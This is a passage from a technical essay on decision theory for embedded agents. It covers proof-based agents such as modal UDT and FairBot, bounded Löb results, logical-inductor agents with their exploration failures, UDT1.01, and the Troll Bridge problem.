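        if PA proves "Aᵢ → Uⱼ":
            take action i
if no proof exists, take action 1
```

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $5 and action 2 taking the $10. Outcome 1 is getting $10 and outcome 2 is getting $5, so the world's formulas are U₁ ↔ A₂ and U₂ ↔ A₁.

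1. The agent first asks whether PA proves A₁ → U₁, "if I take the $5, I get $10". Since U₁ is equivalent to A₂ and the agent takes exactly one bill, this sentence is equivalent to A₂. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $10, the agent takes the $5.
2. Otherwise, the agent asks whether PA proves A₂ → U₁. It does, from the code of the world, so the agent takes the $10.

Together these steps give A₂ ↔ ¬□A₂, which is the equation for Gödel's sentence. The agent therefore takes the $10 if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes the $10, but PA can't prove that it will. The agent has no explicit chicken rule, but its first step has the same effect. If the list began with the $10, the first search would succeed immediately. PA could then prove which bill the agent takes and also prove every payoff for the $5, but the agent would never use those proofs.

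### Problems where only the action matters

A decision problem is extensional if the outcome depends only on the action the agent takes, not on how the agent chooses it. It is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This holds automatically if the action appears only outside boxes in the world's formulas.

If a problem refers to the agent's action inside a box, the way the agent chooses can matter. Suppose an agent wins a prize if PA can prove that it takes the $10. An agent programmed to always take the $10 wins. The modal UDT agent that lists the $5 first also takes the $10 but doesn't win, because PA can't prove that it takes the $10.

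For any modal decision theory T, there is an "evil" extensional problem that defeats it, even though extensional problems may seem fair to every agent. An agent gets the best outcome if its action differs from the one T would take in this same problem, and the second best if the two match. This description is circular, but T refers to the world only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem ensures that T's action is uniquely determined. T matches itself and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best.

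So no modal decision theory gets the best possible outcome in every extensional problem. This isn't strong evidence that T reasons badly, because T would have matched its own output whatever it returned. The agent that beats T also needs a designer who knows what T does. The same device caused trouble earlier for attempts to define a fair problem for FDT.

Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can overcome any one of these problems if it has the right extra information. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an added axiom. The strengthened agent is still a modal decision theory, because PA with φ proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. One only has to replace □ψ in its formulas with □(φ → ψ). The proof runs as follows:

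1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes i. Let φ state all of these facts.
2. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA with φ proves "if I take action i, I get outcome f(i)" for every action.
3. Let j* be the best outcome that any action yields. By step 2, the agent's search stops at j* or at a better outcome.
4. Since φ is true and PA is sound, the sentence the agent acts on is also true, so the agent really gets that outcome. No action yields anything better than j*, so it gets j*.

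The evil problem for modal UDT with two actions illustrates the theorem. Without an extra axiom, the agent can prove that its action will match modal UDT's, and so that it won't get the best outcome. If it could also prove that some action leads to the best outcome, it could prove that it doesn't take that action. But it would take the action on finding the proof that it leads to the best outcome, so no such proof exists if PA is sound. The agent settles for the second-best outcome and takes action 1. With this fact as an axiom, a strengthened agent could prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome and would take it, but the strengthened agent has an evil problem of its own.

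Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the theorem, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given modal decision theory T if modal UDT's proof system is sound and proves both which action i T takes and which outcome j T gets. Because the problem is provably extensional, the system also proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j" for the modal UDT agent. The agent's search must stop at this proof or at a proof of an outcome at least as good, and soundness ensures that the agent gets the outcome it has proved. So the agent doesn't need to know what every action leads to. If T always takes the best action, this gives Fallenstein's original result.

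According to a comment on that post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a single series of axioms that covers every case. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true only at levels below n, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ rules those levels out. The truth value of any formula without letters stops changing at some level, so for a large enough n, PA with this axiom either proves or refutes the formula. The first axiom in the series states that PA is consistent, and the second that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. A designer who knew the problem could calculate a sufficient n, because a procedure exists for deciding whether GL proves a given formula. But no single n is enough for every problem, because for each n, the agent with that axiom also has an evil problem.

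### When the world predicts by proof

These guarantees depend on the world running the agent. If a Predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, the world's formulas contain the action inside a box, and the optimality theorem may no longer apply. Consider two worlds where the agent chooses between actions a and b:

- In the first world, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes a.
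- In the second world, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes b.

No modal decision theory succeeds in both worlds, although an agent that always takes a succeeds in the first and one that always takes b succeeds in the second. A modal decision theory refers to its world only inside boxes, and every boxed sentence is true at level 0, so at that level it takes the same action in both worlds. A sentence that PA proves must be true at every level. So if that action is a, PA can't prove that the agent takes b in the second world, and if it is b, PA can't prove that the agent takes a in the first.

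Suppose modal UDT lists a before b. It gets the good outcome in the first world. In the second world it actually takes b, but PA can't prove this because the agent takes a at levels 0 and 1. The agent therefore gets the bad outcome.

Modal UDT takes the wrong bill in a variant of the five-and-ten problem. This is more worrying than the previous failure, which one might blame on the Predictor being too weak to recognise the right action. As before, the $5 bill is worth $5. The $10 bill is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. If PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that does take the $10, so any agent that takes the $10 gets $10.

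The levels show what modal UDT does if it lists the $10 first:

| Level | First search that succeeds | Bill taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "If I take the $10, I get $10" | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | "If I take the $5, I get $10" | $5 | $5 |
| 2 and above | "If I take the $5, I get $5" | $5 | $5 |

The agent takes the $10 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and therefore also proves that the agent doesn't take it. So "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true at every level, and PA proves it. The final row shows that the agent actually takes the $5. It makes the same choice if the $5 is listed first.

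The agent has no warning that something has gone wrong, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill and doesn't rule out either action. Taking the $5 is optimal by the definition that Slepnev's oracle agent satisfied. That definition relies on what PA can prove about an action the agent doesn't take. In PA, the agent can take the $10 only if PA is inconsistent, which is a bad guide to what would happen if a working agent took the $10. If the agent also assumes that PA is consistent, it takes the $10, but the failure returns if the world tests for a proof that uses the same extra assumption.

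### Two programs that predict each other

Two agents can also predict each other by proof. Suppose each player in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that can read the other's source code. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Mihály Bárász, Christiano and others showed that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

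This is surprising because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The two programs are identical, so p describes both.

1. By FairBot's code, p ↔ □p.
2. So PA proves □p → p.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.
4. Each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The equation p ↔ □p has only one solution, mutual cooperation. At level 0, □p is true, so p is true. That makes □p true at level 1, so p is true there too, and so on at every level. This rules out mutual defection, which looks equally self-consistent because neither copy would then find a proof of cooperation.

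The two programs don't have to be identical. Let p mean that the first cooperates and q that the second does, with p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. If PA proves "p and q", both programs cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to "p and q" in the same way. FairBot only needs a proof about what its opponent does, so it avoids a problem with the causal graph approach, in which an agent might defect against a copy of itself written in another programming language. If PA is sound, FairBot also can't be exploited, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates.

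FairBot achieves this without a theory of logical counterfactuals, since it never considers what would happen if it defected. No program can ever defect while FairBot cooperates with it, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. This is a reply to an argument a causal decision theorist could make about two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms. The argument is that one of them should print "defect", because by then its opponent has already found the proof and nothing printed in one room affects the other. Because its rule is fixed, FairBot sometimes misses an easy gain. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting.

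### Proof searches that stop

FairBot as described needs a halting oracle or unlimited time. Critch studies a version that a computer can run, FairBotₖ, which checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". To show that two copies cooperate, Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem for sentences p(k) that depend on a number k:

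If PA proves, for all k, that □f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k.

Here f(k) is the length limit on proofs of p(k). Let E(n) be an upper bound on how many characters PA needs to prove that an n-character proof exists. The theorem requires f(k) to eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. For FairBotₖ, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. FairBotₖ's code gives □ₖp(k) → p(k), so the copies cooperate once k is large enough.

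The logarithm explains why a limited search can succeed. The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Critch instead uses ψ(k), which is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". He then proves ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying this proof to one value of k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log k characters in binary. So ψ(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows. For this to work, the proof system must have an efficient notation for numbers and, in Critch's version, allow abbreviations so that long expressions don't have to be repeated.

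Critch extends the result to programs that differ in both code and search limit. Each program must cooperate whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. G(ℓ) must exceed 6f(2^ℓ), for some function f that grows faster than E(c log k) but more slowly than k. Critch estimates that E(n) can be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, which would allow f(k) = (log₂ k)². G(ℓ) must then exceed 6ℓ², which is six million extra characters of proof for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. If both programs meet these conditions and have large enough search limits, they cooperate.

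Critch assumed this estimate of E without proving it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a specific proof system based on PA and check the bounded theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They prove only that E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the theorem applies E to numbers that are tiny compared with k. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays larger than k until k reaches about 2¹⁰⁸, so a threshold based on this bound would be far beyond any real computer. The true threshold may be much lower, but the proof shows only that one exists. Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem.

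Proving that a bounded search fails is harder still. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the proof system is sound, the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters. In general, proving that a search has failed may take a longer proof than the search allows.

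Because of this, some matches have no known outcome. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within k characters, that its opponent is identical to a certain other program. FairBotₖ isn't that other program, so the search fails and this program cooperates with it. But for FairBotₖ to cooperate too, it must prove within k characters that the search fails. Such a proof would yield another proof, of about the same length, that the system contains no contradiction shorter than about k characters, and nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. A bounded Predictor would have the same difficulty with modal UDT, which takes an action partly because its searches for something better have failed.

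## Assigning probabilities to one's own actions

An agent that can't prove what its options lead to can still estimate their consequences. It can treat "my algorithm outputs a" as a mathematical sentence it is unsure of, assign the sentence a probability, and calculate its expected payoff if the sentence is true. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This is the EDT rule from Newcomb's problem, with probabilities extended to the agent's own computation. The rule never divides by zero as long as the agent gives every action a nonzero probability. The agent also needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, which logical inductors provide.

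### A market in mathematical sentences

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced the logical inductor in 2016. It revises its probabilities every day, using a simulated betting market:

1. A theorem prover adds new sentences to a list of proved ones each day, and every provable sentence eventually appears on it. According to *Logical Induction Incomplete*, the inductor sits downstream of this prover and turns the sentences that are still unproved into probabilities.
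2. Every sentence has a price between 0 and 1, which is its probability. A share in the sentence pays $1 if the prover proves it and nothing if the prover refutes it.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. A trader is an efficient program that converts the day's prices into orders, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
4. The inductor gives each trader a limited budget, adds their orders together, and looks for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit, however the open questions turn out. A fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

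The resulting prices meet a no-exploitation condition: no trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Traders can still make some money, so an inductor may be wrong for a long time, but it can't be wrong forever in a way that an efficient program could keep profiting from.

For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" were 0.20 for every large n. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 20 cents a share and paying out a dollar about one time in ten. It would gain an average of 10 cents a share and could do this forever. The inductor's prices for digits that are still hard to compute must therefore settle near 0.10.

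Traders can also bet on what will happen if some condition holds. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the ratio c, the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. A trader who buys one share in "φ and ψ" and sells c shares in ψ pays nothing up front. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void. If ψ is true, the trader pays c and receives $1 if φ is also true.

Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n and Uₙ its payoff. The agent uses these prices to compute the expected value of Uₙ given Aₙ = a for each action a, then takes the action with the highest value.

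### Beliefs about an action the agent never takes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this rule can fail in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent simply receives the bill it takes. Suppose the agent is nearly certain to take the $5, and the market has these prices:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 and gets 5 | 0.9990 |
| The agent takes the $10 and gets 10 | 0.0001 |
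| The agent takes the $10 and gets 0 | 0.0009 |

The expected payoffs are:

given the $5: (0.9990 × 5) / 0.9990 = 5

given the $10: (0.0001 × 10 + 0.0009 × 0) / 0.0010 = 1

So the agent takes the $5. If the last two prices changed places, the $10 would have an expected payoff of 9 and the agent would take it. Its choice depends on a difference of 0.0008 between the prices of two very unlikely sentences.

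*Two Major Obstacles* describes a logical inductor whose market never corrects the mistake. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it all on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff at 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. A rival trader with the correct value for the $10 can't profit from it, because its bets about the $10 are void too. The no-exploitation condition therefore holds, and the agent takes the $5 every day.

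In the proof-based version of the problem, the agent reached a false belief through Löb's theorem, and its own choice then kept that belief from being tested. When the agent assigns probabilities to its actions instead, no such derivation is needed, because any belief about an action it doesn't take will persist untested.

One commenter on the post pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle can solve the problem without a chicken rule. Another replied that a modified inductor would solve it too, if it immediately gave every proved sentence probability 1 and followed the rules of propositional logic. It would then have to assign probability 0 to "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0", since the code of the world refutes it. But inductors are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove the payoffs and must generalise from experience.

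A reader asked whether the rich trader was too special a case, and suggested forcing the market to give every action a minimum probability. The reply was that inductors are hard to analyse except by looking at worst cases, and that the suggestion wouldn't help. The trader's bets are void unless the agent takes the $10, so the trader loses no money just because the market gives that action some probability.

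### Trying every action occasionally

Suppose the agent sometimes ignores its expectations and takes each action with a small probability ε. The agent is a deterministic program, so it uses a pseudorandom computation whose result the market can't predict that day.

If ε is 1%, exploration makes the agent take the $10 about 100 times in 10,000 days. The rich trader has been holding down the price of "the $10 bill is worth 10" by selling conditional bets on it for almost nothing. It now loses about $100 over this period for each bet it sells per day. Eventually it can't afford to keep the price down. The expected payoff of the $10 then rises above 5, and the agent takes the $10 on purpose. From then on it takes the $5 only about 1% of the time, and its average payoff is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95.

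Exploration is dangerous when some actions are disastrous. If one option is fatal and the agent tries it with probability 0.1% at each decision, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Exploration also gives the agent two ways to take the same action, and a Predictor may foresee one but not the other. *Embedded Agency* made this point with the applicant for a job as a security guard. *Two Major Obstacles* works it out for a Predictor with exactly the same beliefs as the agent. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes and also receives a much larger reward for being expected to take the $5. Let this reward be $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. The results are roughly:

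| What the agent usually does | Reward from the forecast | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 (probability 0.99) | 99 | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the $10 (probability 0.01 for the $5) | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the reward is the same whichever bill the agent takes when it explores. In both rows, the agent finds that taking the $10 bill instead of the other one adds $5 to its total. It learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $11 a day, when it could have had about $104.

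The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, each gets 2. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns that it gets more by defecting. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection, but the agent treats this as unrelated to its own choice, and both end up with 1.

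These agents follow EDT, which is supposed to favour one-boxing and cooperating with a copy, but they behave like CDT agents because exploration works like a randomised experiment. Exploration removes the correlation between the agent's action and everything that influenced the forecast, and that correlation was the agent's reason to cooperate under EDT.

If the Predictor can foresee the exploration, the correlation returns. The agent then gets about $105 when it explores by taking the $5 and only $10 when it explores by taking the $10, so it learns to take the $5. The method therefore works only if the Predictor can predict the exploration but the agent's own market cannot.

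### When the agent knows too much

Even with a powerful Predictor, the agent can go wrong because of a mathematical fact it has already worked out. In the second problem from *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent knows the value of a bit b. The Predictor is much stronger in every other respect but doesn't know b and assigns each value probability ½. It knows exactly what the agent would do if told either value. The agent again chooses between the bills. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, here $100, provided the Predictor forecasts that it would take the $5 if b were 0.

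| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 if b = 0, $10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |
| Always $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Always $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10 if b = 0, $5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.50 |

The inductor agent almost always takes the $10. When b is 0, no reward is available, so the larger bill is better. When b is 1, nothing the agent does that day affects what it would have done if b were 0. Experience confirms both judgements, so more exploration won't change them.

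This is counterfactual mugging with a computed bit instead of a coin. *Two Major Obstacles* compares this seemingly contrived problem to keeping secrets. People with no secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing socially disadvantages them somewhat, because a policy of refusing protects them whenever they do have one. Poker players disguise weak and strong hands for a similar reason.

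UDT would pick the best policy using a prior that gives b even odds. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its beliefs don't come from updating one fixed probability distribution. *Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to get closer to such a prior. Each day's beliefs form a complete probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, with each bit giving the truth value of one basic sentence. According to *Two Major Obstacles*, this doesn't give UDT the prior it needs either.

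### UDT1.01

In a later series of posts, *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to give logical inductors the kind of early beliefs that UDT needs and to adapt the theory to agents with limited computing power. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains that UDT 1.1 has to choose among an enormous number of policies in worlds that may respond to the whole policy. Some of those worlds give high utility only if the agent follows one exact policy in all conceivable circumstances, and low utility otherwise. No algorithm can learn to do well in all of them, so the agent has to assume something about its world.

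Diffractor assumes that changing the probability of an action in one situation affects what happens in another by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. The agent therefore needs only one number for each action and pair of situations. With two actions, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, that is about two million numbers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces this to about two thousand by recording only how each action affects the agent's expected utility, without working out which situations it affects. The count still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

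The agent then improves its policy gradually. It predicts what it will do in every situation, works out which action it would gain most from taking slightly more often, and takes that action. Suppose it can have a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The average payoff is:

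p(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. The agent fights whenever it predicts that p is below 1/4 and plays safe whenever it predicts that p is higher. Any confident prediction is therefore wrong, and an inductor's price for "the agent fights" has to stay near 1/4. The agent fights about a quarter of the time without randomizing.

An agent has to decide whether to act on its current beliefs or its later ones, since it will understand its situation better later. It usually has good reason to let its later self choose. If one of two actions is worth 10 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one, choosing now yields 5 on average, while waiting to find out which is better yields 10. This argument fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but is too simple to predict what the later self will do, or if the later self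 will predictably misjudge its options.

UDT1.01 therefore adds up four kinds of effect:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, as when the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker forecasts payment, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the forecast affected.
- For effects on branches that didn't happen, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.
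- A correction covers cases where an early commitment has a power of its own that the later self would overlook.

None of these is an absolute constraint. Effects on the future can outweigh the earlier self's wishes if they turn out to be far more important than that self imagined.

The agent must be able to determine what an earlier version of itself would have believed about a question that version never considered. A standard logical inductor doesn't make this possible. According to *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, its traders may base a bet on the price of any sentence they can name, so computing one price requires computing all of them. Determining whether a trader had overspent would also require checking every bet it might make.

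Diffractor's remedy arranges sentences in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with sentences of length n on floor n. A trader starts at the bottom with a limited amount of money. Its bets on each floor can depend only on prices from that day or earlier, for sentences on that floor or below. It then leaves some of its remaining money on the floor for the next day and carries the rest up. Each price therefore depends on finitely many others, and the money a trader brings to a floor limits what it can bet there. This makes it possible to calculate what an early inductor would have believed about a long sentence, with only a little extra computing time for longer sentences.

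Three problems remain. First, traders can no longer use the prices of long sentences to correct those of short ones, and Diffractor needed such a bet to argue that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01. Second, traders can push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent. They could make the agent believe that its choices in a great many situations strongly affect its past, which would lock it into bad decisions permanently. Making traders bid for influence in an auction might prevent this, but Diffractor hadn't worked out how. Third, early beliefs about very long sentences will be unreliable, because a trader that moves its money into bets on them must wait a very long time to get it back.

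Diffractor says the attempt didn't quite succeed. The plan was for ten posts with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series lists only five.

### One model of the world and the agent

Bayesian agents have a fixed prior, and they can include themselves in it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study an agent that uses a single model to predict both what it will observe and what it will do. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans optimally. AIXI is not part of the environments it considers. Meulemans and colleagues replace these environments with universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent gives each universe an initial weight, then updates the weights by Bayes'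 rule after each observation and each of its own actions.

To evaluate an action, the agent first updates as if it had just taken it. Suppose it faces a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives probability 0.45 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.10 to one where each tosses a separate coin. The overall probability that the agent cooperates is 0.5. If it does, the probability that its copy also cooperates is (0.45 + 0.025)/0.5 = 0.95. If it defects, that probability is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. The expected payoffs are:

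cooperate: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.90

defect: 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10

The evidential agent therefore cooperates. The causal version updates on observations but not on the agent's own actions, so the probability that the copy cooperates is 0.5 whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so the agent defects. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it permits this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. They set FDT aside because they consider it hard to formalise for a long series of choices.

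The theory makes two main assumptions. One is a grain of uncertainty, which means that the agent gives every possible history of actions and observations a probability above zero. This prevents division by zero, and including one completely random universe is enough to ensure it. The other is a grain of truth. Let ρ(h) be the probability the agent's model gives to a history h, and ν(h) the probability that the true universe gives it. The assumption holds if there is some constant C > 0 such that

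ρ(h) ≥ C × ν(h) for every finite history h.

This is true whenever the real universe, including the agent itself, is one of the hypotheses and starts with a positive weight.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions of the entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The result holds even if the world changes, so the world may contain other agents that are still learning. If those agents also have a grain of truth, they all come to predict one another correctly, including what each predicts about the others.

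They also prove that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their beliefs about these correlations are correct. In the standard Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' choices as independent of its own, so two copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, whereas in an embedded equilibrium they can cooperate.

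The word "subjective" matters, because the convergence theorem covers only what actually happens. An agent can satisfy both assumptions and still make the five-and-ten mistake. Suppose it gives these weights to three universes:

| Weight | The agent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Always takes the $5 | Always 5 |
| 0.09 | Takes either bill at random | 5 for the $5 bill, 0 for the $10 bill |
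| 0.01 | Takes either bill at random | 0, 5 or 10 at random |

Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, leaving an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 5 for taking the $5. Experimenting has no value either, because the $10 doesn't pay more on average than the $5 in any of these universes. So the agent always takes the $5, which makes the first universe's predictions exactly right. The grain of truth holds and the agent comes to predict its own future perfectly, but it never learns that the $10 bill is worth $10.

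The grain of truth condition is also hard to satisfy with several agents. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out the best response to its list. That response may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list, and so on. AIXI has this problem because its behaviour is too complex to be among the computable environments it considers.

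One solution extends earlier work by Benja Fallenstein and others on reflective oracles. These hypothetical devices answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and avoid contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Meulemans and colleagues also define a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and prove that it exists. Both constructions are mathematical ideals that no one could run as programs, but they cover all computable universes and provide the grain of truth.

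Because these agents favor simple universes, they also have reason to expect others to resemble them. A universe where two agents share a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the description specifies the program only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That doesn't guarantee cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the resemblance may fall short of the earlier 75% threshold.

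The theory also inherits EDT's other verdicts. Its agents pay the sender of the termite letter, and once they are safely in town, they refuse to pay the driver unless they expect to need a lift again.

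## The Troll Bridge problem: an action as evidence of faulty reasoning

Evidential agents and proof-searching agents both evaluate an action by working out what else would be true if they took it. This can go wrong if only a faulty reasoner would take the action, because an agent that supposes it takes the action must then also suppose that its own reasoning is faulty. Abram Demski describes such a problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

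An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in PA, and the troll acts if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

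The agent works much like modal UDT. It looks first for a proof that an action yields 10, then for a proof that one yields 0. For each payoff it checks crossing before staying, and it stays if it finds no proof. The agent proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, even though PA is almost certainly consistent and crossing would therefore seem to earn it 10.

### The proof that the bridge blows up

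Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

| Step | Reasoning in PA | What the step assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose PA proves L. | Nothing |
| 2 | Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then PA proves that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0. | It crosses only after finding one of these proofs, and stays by default |
| 3 | Either result contradicts L unless the agent stays, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. | Nothing |
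| 4 | PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", since a false premise implies anything. Finding that proof makes the agent cross, so PA proves that it crosses. | It looks for this proof first, and PA can tell this from its code |
| 5 | PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. | Nothing |
| 6 | So if PA proves L, then L is true. | Nothing |
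| 7 | By Löb's theorem, PA proves L. | Nothing |

PA also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that crossing yields anything better than −10, so the agent stays.

Demski's own derivation first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A reader pointed out that this isn't valid, because the theorem requires a proof of "if L is provable, then L" that doesn't rest on an extra assumption. The derivation in the table avoids this problem by first assuming that L is provable.

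The levels used earlier for provability logic give the same result:

| Level | First search that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "If I cross, I get 10" | Cross | −10 |
| 1 | "If I stay, I get 10" | Stay | 0 |
| 2 and above | "If I stay, I get 0" | Stay | 0 |

The agent crosses only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, so L is true at every level. Modal UDT rejected the $10 bill for the same reason when the bill's value depended on what PA could prove. An agent with the extra axiom that PA is consistent would cross this bridge, but it would not cross if the troll tested the consistency of the enlarged system instead.

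Step 2 depends on what the agent does by default. A reader objected that if the agent crossed by default, it might cross without having proved anything, and the argument would fail. Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on an arbitrary default, and that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default, though he hadn't checked that version in detail. He allows the troll to be tailored to the agent, provided that defenders of the decision theory in question agree that the troll is punishing a bad reason.

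### Short proofs and genuine counterfactuals

Eisenstat's example predates the troll story. It answered Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that proof length separates genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Suppose PA has a short proof of "if φ, then ψ" but only much longer proofs of "if φ, then not ψ", or none at all. According to the conjecture, ψ is then what would happen if φ were true. The conjecture works well in Newcomb's problem. One can prove from a few lines of the world's code that taking both boxes yields 1,000, but to prove that it yields 5,000,000, one must first prove that the agent takes one box.

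*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a world where action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. One would expect action 1 to pay 10, but PA proves that it pays 0:

1. Let T be PA with one extra axiom, "A() = 1 and U() is not 0".
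2. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
3. T also proves that the agent's search succeeded, because the agent took action 1. So T proves that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA can verify the successful search, so it also proves A() = 1. T therefore proves that PA proves the extra axiom.
4. Adding a sentence that PA already proves can't make PA inconsistent. So T proves its own consistency.
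5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means that it proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0, because it can't prove its own consistency. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Even someone unsure what would happen if the agent took action 1 has no reason to be certain of that outcome.

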